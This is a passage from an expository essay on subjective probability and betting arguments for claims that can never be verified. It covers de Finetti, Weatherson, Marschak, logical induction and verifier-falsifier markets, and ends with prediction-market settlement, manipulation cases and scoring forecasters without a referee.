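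Suppose an agent sets a price of 0.6 on "an odd number of raindrops fell on London last winter" and 0.6 on "an even number did". If anyone could count the drops, an opponent could take 20 cents from her, as with the same prices for life and no life on Mars. Since nobody can, she loses no more money with these prices than with 0.5 and 0.5. Scoring rules don't separate the two pairs of prices either. Berkovitz writes de Finetti's squared-error penalty with an extra factor, which is 1 for a verifiable event and 0 for an unverifiable one, so every report about the raindrops has the same penalty, zero. The agent may still have expectations about the raindrops, but on this account they are neither coherent nor incoherent, so they don't count as probabilities, which must be coherent.

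Ramsey took a Dutch book to be a sign of inconsistent valuations, and that inconsistency would not depend on a payout. Berkovitz replies that de Finetti can't have meant this by coherence, because valuations of bets about raindrops could be inconsistent in the same way, and de Finetti's notion doesn't apply to those bets. This objection is about how to read de Finetti and doesn't show that Ramsey was wrong. But a follower of Ramsey has to explain what the agent is valuing, since a ticket that can never pay is worth nothing however it is described.

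De Finetti called the notion of verifiability "often vague and illusive" and accepted that it has degrees and shades of meaning. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti was willing to count highly theoretical or idealised kinds of verification, because a strict definition would have kept people from using probability where it could help them. The claim that Mars once had life is an intermediate case. One good fossil would verify it, but it is hard to imagine a search thorough enough to disprove it.

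If verifiability comes in degrees, a loss can be possible without being guaranteed. Suppose the seller of any Mars ticket must refund its price if the question is still open on an agreed date. An agent who pays 60 cents each for $1 tickets on life and on no life loses 20 cents if somebody settles the question by then and nothing otherwise. Her expected loss is 5 cents if the chance of settlement is one in four, and a fiftieth of a cent if it is one in a thousand. She can never gain from these prices, so they remain a mistake as long as settlement is possible, but she has less reason to correct them as settlement becomes less likely.

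### Who keeps the money

Berkovitz's claim that an unconcluded bet costs nothing assumes that the buyer hasn't already paid. Flaminio and colleagues have her pay at once, and they reach a different result. They call a sentence a *fact* if the bettors already know whether it is true, an *event* if they don't know but could learn that it is true or that it is false, and *inaccessible* if they could never learn which it is. Their example of the last kind is that a specific number of raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter.

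Flaminio and colleagues prove that the only coherent price for a ticket on an inaccessible sentence is zero, because a buyer who pays anything is certain to lose it. The same is true of the sentence's negation, so "the number was odd" and "the number was not odd" must both have a price of zero, although in classical logic one of them is true. They conclude that some probabilities have no meaning as guides to choice.

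If the buyer pays in advance, zero is a coherent price for a ticket on an unverifiable event, but it doesn't measure how likely she thinks the event is. She may think an odd number is as likely as an even one, in which case her degree of belief in each is above zero.

### Events that nobody can verify together

Sometimes people could verify either of two events but not both. Suppose a laboratory has one grain of Martian rock and two tests, each of which destroys the grain. One test would show whether the grain contains a certain carbon compound, and the other whether it once lay in water. An agent names 0.8 for the compound, 0.7 for water and 0.2 for both. The ordinary axioms forbid this, because they require

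P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

which here would be 1.3.

If the laboratory could run both tests, an opponent could sell the agent two tickets for a total of $150, one paying $100 if the compound is present and the other paying $100 if water is, and buy from her for $20 a ticket paying $100 if both are present. She would have paid $130 net and could get back at most $100. But the laboratory can run only one test. Suppose sellers must refund any ticket the test leaves unsettled. If the laboratory tests for the compound and finds it, the agent makes $20 on that ticket and the other two are refunded, so these bets no longer guarantee her a loss.

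On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti's theory therefore imposes weaker conditions on such pairs. The equation above holds only for events that somebody could verify together. For other pairs, "A and B" and "A or B" have no probability. This is a strict way to treat the ticket on "both", since a test that finds no compound would at least refute it.

*The World According to de Finetti* (Berkovitz, 2012) applies the idea to quantum mechanics, in which nobody can measure certain pairs of quantities together, such as a particle's position and momentum. The philosopher Arthur Fine argued that giving all the quantities in certain experiments a single joint probability distribution is equivalent to accepting inequalities that quantum mechanics violates. If Fine is right, the view that coherent beliefs must always fit a single distribution conflicts with quantum mechanics. A follower of de Finetti can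 reject that distribution because no experiment could verify all the quantities together.

### Winning by discovery

De Finetti's restriction concerns events that nobody *could* verify. In 1983, the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that a bet on an event wins only when somebody discovers that the event happened, like the Mars ticket that pays on evidence. This applies even to events that people could verify but might not.

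Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, illustrates this with tickets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. A criminal jury had acquitted Simpson, and a civil jury had held him liable for her death. Suppose a winning ticket pays $1, plus interest at market rates from the day of the bet to compensate for the wait. Weatherson argues that it might still make sense to offer less than 50 cents each for a ticket on "he did it" and a ticket on "he didn't", because people may never find out, in which case neither ticket pays.

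The standard objection is that prices adding up to less than $1 allow a Dutch book, because an opponent could buy both tickets and collect $1. Harman replies, and Weatherson agrees, that this begs the question by assuming that one of the tickets must win, when neither pays unless somebody discovers the truth.

Harman used the point to argue against explaining the meaning of logical words such as "or" in terms of probabilities. He thought this would lead to intuitionistic logic, which he considered a mistake. In *intuitionistic logic*, a person may assert "A or B" only when in a position to assert A or B individually, so "A or not-A" is not a logical law. Weatherson instead uses the argument to recommend intuitionistic logic to people who reject ordinary probability. Some of them, including Schmeidler, give up additivity so that an agent without evidence can have little confidence in a claim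 and also little in its negation. Weatherson keeps additivity and changes the logic instead.

### Weatherson's theorem

Weatherson places four conditions on degrees of belief:

1. A logical falsehood has a probability of 0.
2. A logical truth has a probability of 1.
3. If A entails B, the probability of A is no higher than the probability of B.
4. P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Under classical logic, these amount to the ordinary axioms. "A or not-A" is a logical truth and "A and not-A" is a logical falsehood, so the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1. Under intuitionistic logic, "A and not-A" still has a probability of 0, but "A or not-A" may have any probability up to 1. A bettor can then pay 40 cents for "he did it" and 10 cents for "he didn't", as long as she would pay 50 cents for "he did it or he didn't".

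Weatherson proves that a bettor's prices are coherent exactly when they satisfy these conditions under intuitionistic logic. The prices are *incoherent* if she values one finite collection of $1 tickets above another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much. Weatherson assumes that she values a collection at the sum of its tickets' prices, and that a ticket on "A or B" wins exactly when a ticket on A or a ticket on B wins.

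To prove that coherent prices satisfy the conditions, we find a bad pair of collections for each violation. If the bettor violates the fourth condition, we compare these:

| What people discover | Payout of tickets on A and on B | Payout of tickets on "A or B" and on "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly one of them | $1 | $1 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |

The two collections always pay the same, so coherence requires her to value them equally, which is the fourth condition. If she violates the third condition, she values a ticket on A more than a ticket on B, even though the ticket on B wins whenever the ticket on A does.

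The proof in the other direction uses the idea of counting winners. For any collection, repeated use of the fourth condition shows that the sum of the tickets' prices equals

P(at least one wins) + P(at least two win) + P(at least three win) + …,

and so on up to the number of tickets. With two tickets, this is just the fourth condition again. Now suppose that one collection is guaranteed to pay at least as much as another. If at least two tickets in the second collection win, at least two in the first must win, and the same holds for every other number. By the third condition, each term in the sum for the first collection is at least as large as the matching term for the second. The bettor therefore never values the second collection more highly, and her prices are coherent.

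Weatherson admits that it is "obviously unrealistic and economically suspect" to assume that bettors value a collection of bets by adding up their prices. The ordinary Dutch book argument has the same weakness.

The assumption about "or" causes a separate problem. Suppose someone sells a $1 ticket on "the first life on Mars began there or came from elsewhere". A rover then finds a fossil, but nobody can tell where the first life came from. An ordinary issuer would pay, since the fossil proves that one or the other is true. Under Weatherson's rule the ticket has not won, because neither a ticket on "began there" nor a ticket on "came from elsewhere" would have won.

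If the issuer does pay, sensible prices can violate the fourth condition. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a fossil will be found, but only a 0.03 probability that anyone will prove life began there and a 0.02 probability that anyone will prove it came from elsewhere. She should pay 3 cents and 2 cents for the separate tickets but 20 cents for the combined one. The theorem holds for tickets that follow the intuitionist's rule, but real issuers may have no reason to use it.

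### The Mars ticket without an announcement

To measure an agent's probability with a coin, we earlier supposed that somebody would announce the truth about Mars within a year. Suppose instead that on an agreed date a panel will rule that life is confirmed, that it is refuted, or that the question is still open. The panel never confirms or refutes anything wrongly, and buyers pay in advance and get no refunds. An agent who cares only about expected money gives the rulings these probabilities:

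| Ruling | Probability | $100 ticket on life pays | $100 ticket on no life pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life confirmed | 0.20 | $100 | nothing |
| Life refuted | 0.05 | nothing | $100 |
| Question still open | 0.75 | nothing | nothing |

The ticket on life is worth $20 to her and the ticket on no life is worth $5. She makes no error in letting these prices add up to only $25, because an opponent who bought both tickets from her would make $75 if the panel settled the question but lose $25 if it did not. On Weatherson's account, her probability is 0.20 for life, 0.05 for no life and 0.25 for "life or no life".

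A defender of ordinary probability can reply that the first ticket is a bet on "there was life, and the panel confirms it", rather than on life alone, and that the second is a bet on "there was no life, and the panel confirms that". A third ticket, which pays $100 if the question is still open on the agreed date, is worth $75, and the three prices add up to $100. If the agent priced the third ticket at $60, an opponent could buy all three for $85 and make $15 whatever the panel ruled. The ordinary Dutch book argument therefore works for the three rulings, and nobody needs to doubt that Mars either had life or didn't. The third ticket needs an agreed date because a ticket on "nobody will ever find out" could never be declared a winner.

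However, the tickets do not show how the open 0.75 divides between life and no life. Let x be the agent's degree of belief in past life on Mars, supposing that the question stays open. Then

P(life) = 0.20 + 0.75x.

If she is sure there is no life when the question stays open, x is 0 and her probability of life is 0.20. If x is one half, her probability is 0.575, and if x is 1, it is 0.95. Every probability from 0.20 to 0.95 is consistent with all the bets the panel can settle. Betting on more detailed rulings would not help, because no ruling that leaves the question open can pay the believer in life but not the sceptic.

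Refunding the ticket's price whenever the question stays open would change what the agent should pay, but the price still wouldn't measure her overall probability of life. She should then pay up to $80 for the ticket on life, because at that price she has a 0.20 chance of gaining $20 and a 0.05 chance of losing $80. De Finetti used bets like this, which are called off unless some condition is met, to measure *conditional* probabilities. The $80 reflects her probability of life given that the panel settles the question, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 0.80. This probability is high because life is easier to confirm than to refute, and it would be the same whether her overall probability of life was 0.20 or 0.95.

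Weatherson and the defender of ordinary probability agree about the original prices of $20 and $5 but disagree about what those prices measure. Suppose governments cancel most of their missions to Mars, and the probabilities of the three rulings change to 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90. The tickets fall to $8 and $2. If prices measure belief, the cancellations have made the agent less confident both that Mars once had life and that it didn't. On the ordinary account, she can give life a probability of one half before and after the cancellations, and change her mind only about what people will discover. The ordinary account seems better, because the cancellations give her no evidence about ancient Mars.

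Weatherson's description is more attractive to an anti-realist, who thinks that a claim about the past may be neither true nor false if nobody could ever find out. Weatherson grants that many readers will consider a commitment to anti-realism a weakness of the theory.

### What could determine the rest of the belief?

The simplest way to find x is to ask the agent. She might say that an open question would leave her at one half, and she might be right about her own mind. We could help her by asking what she would pay for the ticket if an infallible oracle were about to reveal the truth. If x is one half, the answer is $57.50. But she loses nothing by answering carelessly, and she may have no exact opinion to report. Even if she reports her belief accurately, we can't tell from her report whether it is reasonable.

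The philosopher James Joyce proposed a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on payouts. As Berkovitz explains, Joyce treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimate, unlike a guess, is better the closer it is to the true value. Joyce's example is a baseball player who will bat ten more times. It can make sense to estimate that he will get 3.27 hits, even though that number is impossible, because the estimate may avoid a large error.

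Joyce argued that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible world, on any reasonable measure of distance. De Finetti's squared-error rule is one such measure. It penalises assigning probability 0.6 to both life and no life more than assigning 0.5 to each, whether or not there is life on Mars. Somebody had to observe the result before De Finetti's penalty could be imposed, but Joyce's comparison depends only on whether Mars has life. The agent therefore has a reason to be coherent about life on Mars even if the panel never settles the question and no one can penalise her.

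Berkovitz objects that Joyce conflates two kinds of estimate. Suppose an agent knows that a biased coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads and believes in heads to that degree. If the coin then lands heads, a belief of 0.9 would have been closer to the truth, although 0.3 was the best she could do with her information. Berkovitz concludes that her belief is really determined by its role as an expectation, and that closeness to the truth plays no part. A defender of Joyce could answer that closeness does matter when one set of beliefs is closer to the truth than another in *every* world, because the agent then needs no information to see that she could do better.

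The argument still requires a justification for measuring distance in one of Joyce's ways, and Joyce later acknowledged that he had not justified all of his original conditions on the measure. The argument also assumes that Mars either had life or did not, which an anti-realist denies. Weatherson therefore lists it among the arguments that an intuitionist can reject.

Even if the accuracy argument succeeds, it doesn't determine x. An agent who assigns a probability of 0.20 to Mars having had life and 0.80 to it never having had life is coherent, and so is one who assigns 0.95 and 0.05. The first is more accurate if Mars never had life and the second if it did, so neither is more accurate in every possible world.

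Evidence can narrow the range much further. Suppose geologists try the panel's methods on rocks from Earth whose history they already know, and the agent concludes that the methods would have a 0.4 chance of confirming life on Mars if there had been any. She gives confirmation a probability of 0.20, so

P(life) × 0.4 = 0.20,

and her probability of life must be one half. It follows that x is 0.4. If she thought the methods had a 0.8 chance of success, her probability of life would have to be 0.25 and x would be about 0.07, because a good search that finds nothing is strong evidence that there was nothing to find. People can settle bets about how well the methods work on Earth. They can't settle whether Martian life would have left the same kinds of traces, so the agent still has to make a judgment that no bet will test.

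De Finetti would have approved of this kind of reasoning. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti never regarded subjective probabilities as arbitrary, and told people to consider every aspect of a problem, compare it with other situations and look for the reasons behind other people's estimates. But he also thought no rule could replace judgment, so two careful people may reach different values of x.

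There may also be nothing that determines x. An agent with no useful evidence about the search could accept the whole range from 0.20 to 0.95, like the agents with sets of probabilities in the previous section. She could still put an exact price on every ticket the panel can settle, because her probabilities for the three rulings are exact. The range affects only tickets that nobody can honour.

The results of some choices, though, depend on what is true, even if nobody ever finds out. A cook deciding whether to stun a lobster before boiling it may never learn whether lobsters feel pain. If they do, boiling one without stunning it causes the pain she wants to avoid, whether or not anybody can prove it. This counts against Berkovitz's claim that expectations about unverifiable events have no instrumental value, although de Finetti's flexible idea of verification might allow evidence about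 the lobster's nerves to count. As with Mr Smith's bets, we can't separate what the cook believes from how much she cares by looking at her choice. But she has to choose, and a range as wide as 0.20 to 0.95 could leave her with no answer.

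## Bets on universal laws and mathematical statements

Some bets stay open because of the kind of claim they involve, rather than because evidence has disappeared, as it may have for life on Mars. "Nothing ever travels faster than light" covers all of time, so a panel could never confirm it, although a single faster-than-light signal would refute it. Many scientific laws and mathematical statements have this form.

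### A ticket for each side

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, call a claim *verifiable* if, supposing it is true, people will find out, and *falsifiable* if, supposing it is false, people will find out. "Bob will die" is verifiable, and a ticket on it can pay $1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is only falsifiable, so its ticket pays $1 immediately, and the holder must return the dollar if Bob dies.

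Someone who buys both tickets gets $1 on the first day. If Bob dies, she returns that dollar and collects another, so she always has exactly $1. The Dutch book argument therefore applies to an agent's prices for these two tickets, although it failed for Mars tickets that paid only on proof.

The prices may still be poor measures of belief, because the holder of the "immortal" ticket has interest-free use of a dollar for as long as Bob lives. At 3 per cent interest, someone who is certain that Bob will die in exactly 60 years should pay up to 83 cents for it and up to 17 cents for the other ticket. Adding interest to the payment and the refund solves this. But the issuer must still trust the holder to repay the dollar decades later. If the issuer locks the dollar away to guarantee repayment, the holder can never spend it, because nobody ever confirms that Bob is immortal.

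### Claims that fit neither ticket

*Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, an online post about the same proposal, gives the example "there will exist an immortal man". However long a man has lived, he might die tomorrow, so the statement can't be verified. It can't be refuted either, however many people die, because the immortal man may not have been born yet.

"Some man is immortal" means that there is a man x such that, for every date y after his birth, x is alive on y. Logicians classify claims by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. "Bob will die" and "Bob is immortal" have one layer each, and "some man is immortal" has two.

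Checking a larger part of such a claim each day can give the wrong answer. One rule of this kind would make the ticket worth $1 on day t if the claim is true when x and y can be no larger than t, and nothing otherwise. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh test this rule on the claim that there is a whole number x such that x ≥ y for every whole number y. The claim is false, because x + 1 is always larger than x. But on day 1,000 the rule covers only the numbers up to 1,000, and 1,000 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens every day, so the ticket is always worth $1.

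Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no better rule can work for every claim. Suppose a program computes a daily value for each ticket, and these values approach $1 if the claim is true and zero if it is false. "The values approach $1" means that for every margin there is a day such that, on every later day, the value is within that margin of $1. That statement has three layers, so the program would give every claim an equivalent with only three layers. Tarski's theorem, which limits how far a language can define its own truth, makes this impossible if the claims include all those with four layers. A similar argument rules out logarithmic scoring rules whose payments approach the right amount over time.

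For any computable rule that sets ticket values, logicians can construct a mathematical sentence L that is true exactly when the value of the ticket on L is below 50 cents on infinitely many days. If L is true, the values should approach $1, but they keep falling below 50 cents. If L is false, the values should approach zero, but from some day on they are never below 50 cents. L has only two layers ("for every day there is a later day on which the value is below 50 cents"), so every computable rule fails for some two-layer claims.

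### Urns that nobody will open

Laws about chance also cannot be verified. "In the long run, 30 per cent of the draws from this urn are red" means that, however small a margin we choose, the share of red draws so far eventually stays within that margin of 30 per cent for good. No finite series of draws can confirm or refute this.

In 1966, the economist Jacob Marschak asked a group of statisticians and decision theorists what it could mean to give a universal law a probability. He published their replies in *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities* (Marschak, 1974). He pointed out that people can bet on the next ball from a sealed urn, but not on what the urn contains unless somebody opens it. He wrote that most laws and theories are "urns sealed forever".

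His own answer was to use bets on the draws. Suppose an agent knows that either 70 or 30 per cent of the balls are red, and that each ball goes back after it is drawn. She prices a $1 ticket on red at 60 cents. If f is her probability that the urn is mostly red, then

0.7f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0.6,

so f = 0.75. This also determines her price for a ticket on two reds in a row:

0.75 × 0.7² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.39.

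People can settle both bets without opening the urn. If she names any price other than 39 cents for the second ticket, her prices do not fit any value of f.

Savage replied that for many followers of de Finetti, talk of an unknown quantity may be only a figurative way of describing how observations depend on one another. On this reading, the agent's 0.75 summarises her prices for sequences of draws, and she needs no further opinion about the urn. Most people who replied to Marschak took a similar view.

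It is harder to apply this to a universal law. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the law that every draw will be red, and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over all possible proportions of red balls. Her probability that the first k draws are all red is

0.2 + 0.8 ÷ (k + 1),

which is 0.28 for 9 draws, 0.208 for 99 and 0.2008 for 999. These numbers approach 0.2, and people could settle a bet on any of them. But an agent who gave the law no probability at all, and gave 0.2 to the hypothesis that all but one in a billion of the balls are red, would name almost the same prices. Even the complete infinite list of prices shows that the law has a probability of 0.2 only if we assume countable additivity, which Savage did not require. Without it, the list shows only that the probability is at most 0.2.

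Some of Marschak's correspondents thought his worry was unfounded. Robert Schlaifer wrote that he could imagine betting on a series of trials just as easily if he knew that nobody would ever carry them out. Koichi Miyasawa thought we have to allow imaginary bets. Otherwise, he argued, a passenger's probability that his plane will crash would have no meaning, because he would not live to learn that he had won. This example is not very convincing, since the bet could pay his heirs.

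### Certainty about every theorem

Mathematical statements raise a different problem, because people can often settle them just by thinking. Every digit of π is the same in every state, so in Savage's scheme the event "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" contains either all the states or none. Its probability must be 1 or 0. An agent that satisfies the postulates is therefore certain of every mathematical truth, a requirement known as *logical omniscience*.

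Savage raised this problem himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He conceded that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who quotes the passage, replied that the problem concerns logical consequence in general, not just π.

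The Dutch book argument leads to the same unreasonable requirement. An agent who has not computed the digit might sensibly price a $1 ticket on each possible digit at 10 cents. But an opponent who has computed it can sell her a ticket on a wrong digit, and she will lose her 10 cents in every state. She is incoherent by de Finetti's standard, although her only failing is that she hasn't done a long calculation. She would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every such opponent.

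We could instead require her to respect a logical connection only after somebody has proved it. This removes the unreasonable demand, but it leaves open what her probabilities should be before the proof.

### A market in theorems

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes an answer, which others call *Garrabrant induction*. It requires only that no opponent with limited computing power can exploit the agent without limit.

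Each day, the agent posts prices between $0 and $1 for mathematical sentences, and a theorem prover publishes a growing list of the sentences it has proved. *Traders* buy and sell shares at the posted prices, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Each trader is a program that must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by its net worth in every *world*, meaning every way of labelling all the sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything proved so far true. Some worlds are mathematically impossible, but nobody has proved that yet. In each world, the trader's net worth is its cash plus $1 for every share it holds in a true sentence, less $1 for every such share it has sold and still owes. The trader *exploits* the prices if its net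 worth, over all days and all the worlds still allowed on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits them.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover publishes the sentence on day 20, the trader will have risked at most $10. From then on, every share it buys for 50 cents is worth $1 in every remaining world, so its net worth grows without limit.

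Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute prices that no efficient trader exploits. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader would buy and sell almost nothing. To ensure such prices exist, they require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, they could trade at every price. If their orders have to change gradually, there is a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do neither.

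Prices that no efficient trader exploits have many of the properties we want from beliefs. They converge, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, they satisfy the probability axioms. They also reflect patterns long before the prover confirms them. If the remote digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the agent learns to price "its output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1 by day n, even if running the program would take far longer.

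All these results concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical. The algorithm also does not determine which questions are worth thinking about, so it does not answer what Savage asked about the effort of thinking.

Universal statements remain difficult too. As an agent sees more and more instances of a true universal statement, and eventually all of them, we might want it to approach certainty that the statement is true. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can always do this. If nobody can prove or refute the general claim that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for *every* input, the agent's price for that claim never approaches $1, even though its price for each new instance does.

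### The dollar that nobody pays

In every world, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true. A trader with one share in each therefore counts as having $1 from the start, even if the prover never proves or disproves the sentence and neither share ever pays.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two sentences, A and B, where the prover can prove "A or B" but neither sentence separately. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the prover publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader counts as having made at least $5. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the agent without ever collecting on a share.

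By this standard, the Mars prices of $20 for life and $5 for no life are a mistake, because someone who buys both tickets for $25 counts as having $100. Yet those prices were reasonable for tickets that pay only if the winning claim is proved. Harman's objection to the ordinary Dutch book argument also applies here, since this method of valuation assumes that one of the two tickets must be worth $1.

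If we count only actual payments, the argument for additivity works in only one direction. Let A and B be sentences that cannot both be true, and suppose each ticket pays $1 when someone proves its sentence. If the agent's prices for A and B add up to more than her price for "A or B", the usual set of bets guarantees her a loss, because a proof of A or of B is also a proof of "A or B".

If the separate prices add up to *less* than the combined price, reversing the bets guarantees nothing, because somebody might prove "A or B" without proving either sentence, as with the Martian fossil of unknown origin. Payments therefore require only that

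P(A) + P(B) ≤ P(A or B).

For a sentence and its negation, this means the prices can total at most $1. Ordinary probabilities also satisfy the inequality, so an agent may use them, but she does not need them to avoid losing money. Weatherson restores the equality by changing the logic.

The best defence of Garrabrant and colleagues' method is Ramsey's view that a Dutch book reveals inconsistent valuations. If the agent thinks exactly one of two sentences is true, and values each share by her confidence in its sentence, then valuing the pair at 25 cents is inconsistent whether or not anybody ever pays. But this defence assumes that every mathematical sentence is either true or false, which intuitionists do not accept. The defence also treats the market as a way of calculating consistent beliefs, so the fear of losing real money no longer explains why beliefs should be consistent.

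### Playing a game instead of waiting for a proof

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object to Garrabrant induction for other reasons. It does not connect the price of "there is an x with this property" to the prices of its instances as probability theory would. It also relies on a particular formal theory without giving a reason to trust it. They propose settling bets with a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, in which a *verifier* wins $1 if the claim survives and a *falsifier* wins $1 if it does not.

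The players remove the claim's quantifiers one at a time. If the quantifier is "there is an x", the verifier names a finite set of candidates, and only one of them has to work. If it is "for every y", the falsifier names a finite set of tests, and the claim has to pass them all. Once no quantifiers are left, somebody can check the remaining claim by a fixed time.

The game gives the right answer for "there is an x such that x ≥ y for every y", which is false. Whatever number the verifier names, the falsifier can win by adding one. For the immortal man, the verifier might name Bob and the falsifier might name 1 January 2200. If Bob is alive on that date, the verifier wins. This does not prove that Bob is immortal, but the falsifier could have chosen a later date.

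A ticket is therefore worth what someone would pay to play the verifier's side. That price depends on skill as well as on whether the statement is true. For example, an immortal man may exist even though no verifier can pick him out. The price may also depend on how much computation each side's strategy needs.

Since no computable rule can track truth for every claim, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh aim for a narrower notion of truth. They call a claim *constructively true* if some program playing as the verifier beats every program playing as the falsifier, and *constructively false* if some falsifier program beats every verifier program. In their market, programs trade tickets and play these games, and only a trader's cash counts in deciding whether it has exploited the market. They argue that the price of every constructively true claim approaches $1 and that of every constructively false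 claim approaches $0. For other claims, they say only that the price settles somewhere.

The argument appears to have a gap. It relies on a trader who buys tickets on a constructively true claim whenever they are underpriced and then wins every game. But the rules let players pass while they compute their next move, with no deadline, so a falsifier without a good move can pass forever and leave the trader's money tied up.

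Suppose a program computes the market's prices, and let L be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price falls below 50 cents infinitely often. If L is true, it is constructively true, because whatever day the falsifier names, the verifier can search for a later day with a low price. If L is false, it is constructively false, because some falsifier program names a day after the last low price. So the price of L would have to approach $1 if L is true and zero if L is false. Neither is possible, because the price keeps falling below 50 cents if L is true and eventually stays at or above 50 cents if L is false. A deadline would stop players from stalling, but it would also defeat players who have a winning move and need a long time to compute it.

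The game also needs a final claim that somebody can check. For "Mars once had life", the verifier could name a lake bed and a date three and a half billion years ago, but nobody can go back and look. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh discuss a similar example, "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will reveal Bob's guilt directly, but it is connected with claims that people can check, such as that someone will find evidence against him, or that office supplies will go missing if somebody hires him. They suggest treating his guilt as a hidden variable that explains why these claims tend to be true together. They leave the design of a market for such variables as an open problem.

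## Paying forecasters when the truth is never revealed

An issuer who can never learn whether Bob is guilty, or whether Mars once had life, could still pay forecasters based on something else that bears on the question. Contract theory calls an outcome *observable* if the parties can see it, and *verifiable* if a third party such as a court can establish it. For example, a café owner and her barista may both know that he was rude to customers all summer, but if neither can prove it to a judge, a contract that cuts his pay for rudeness is hard to enforce. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) credits the distinction to the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart and applies it to *prediction markets*, where people trade tickets on events.

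### Who declares the result

Between January 2022 and November 2025, large prediction markets listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, and people traded about $54.4 million on them. The same markets listed only four contracts directly about the civil war in Sudan, and people traded about $41,000 on those. A football match ends with an official score, whereas somebody has to judge whether an army "controls" a city.

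Adegbenro rated contracts from 0 to 4 by how regularly their kind of event recurs and how clear the evidence for settling them is. Sports contracts averaged 3.99, and security and conflict contracts averaged 0.67. The ratings were less successful at predicting which events get a market. In a sample of 131 elections, referendums, coups and similar events, 45 per cent with the top rating had a market, compared with 35 per cent with the lowest. That was half the gap Adegbenro had required in advance. Enough public attention can make up for a contract being hard to settle, as it did for heavily traded contracts on American military action against Venezuela.

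Someone usually has to declare a market's result. On Kalshi, the company itself does this. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question does it, and *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) notes that this person may also trade on it. On Polymarket, someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit. If anyone challenges the proposal, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it, and those who have staked more tokens have more votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised markets, also describes a design that needs no declaration. Holders of winning tickets buy the losing ones for almost nothing and exchange each matching set for $1. Such a market does not settle if traders don't recognise a winner.

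A ticket on Kalshi, Manifold or Polymarket pays according to the declared outcome, which may be wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The contract had about $7 million in trading and settled as "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. Liu, Yang and colleagues also examined about 3,000 disputed markets and found 24 in which traders had more money at stake than an attacker would have needed to control the vote on the outcome. Their analysis leaves out ambiguous markets, such as one on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. Everyone could see his clothes, but traders disagreed about whether they counted as a suit, so the outcome was observable but not verifiable.

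A trader can also change the outcome. In 2026, Polymarket sold contracts that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that large Bitcoin orders in the last ten seconds often changed the result. A side with at least a 90 per cent chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1 per cent of the time, but it lost 34 per cent of the time when a large late order went against it. Dai and colleagues attributed $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 accounts. They identified these accounts by their profits, so some owners may only have been lucky.

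The better evidence came in August, when Polymarket began settling on an average price, soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before, and late orders stopped deciding results.

Nobody can tamper with the history of Mars in this way. But even an honest referee may never learn it, so a market on that history needs a way to pay forecasters without a referee.

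### Scoring people against each other

Suppose several geologists each examine a different grain of Martian rock and report whether it shows signs of life. If we pay any two whose reports agree, a geologist can gain by lying when signs are rare. Suppose a geologist who finds a sign thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a colleague will find one too, while a geologist who finds none puts that chance at 0.05. The geologist who finds a sign then has a 0.7 chance of matching an honest colleague if she denies it, but only a 0.3 chance if she reports it.

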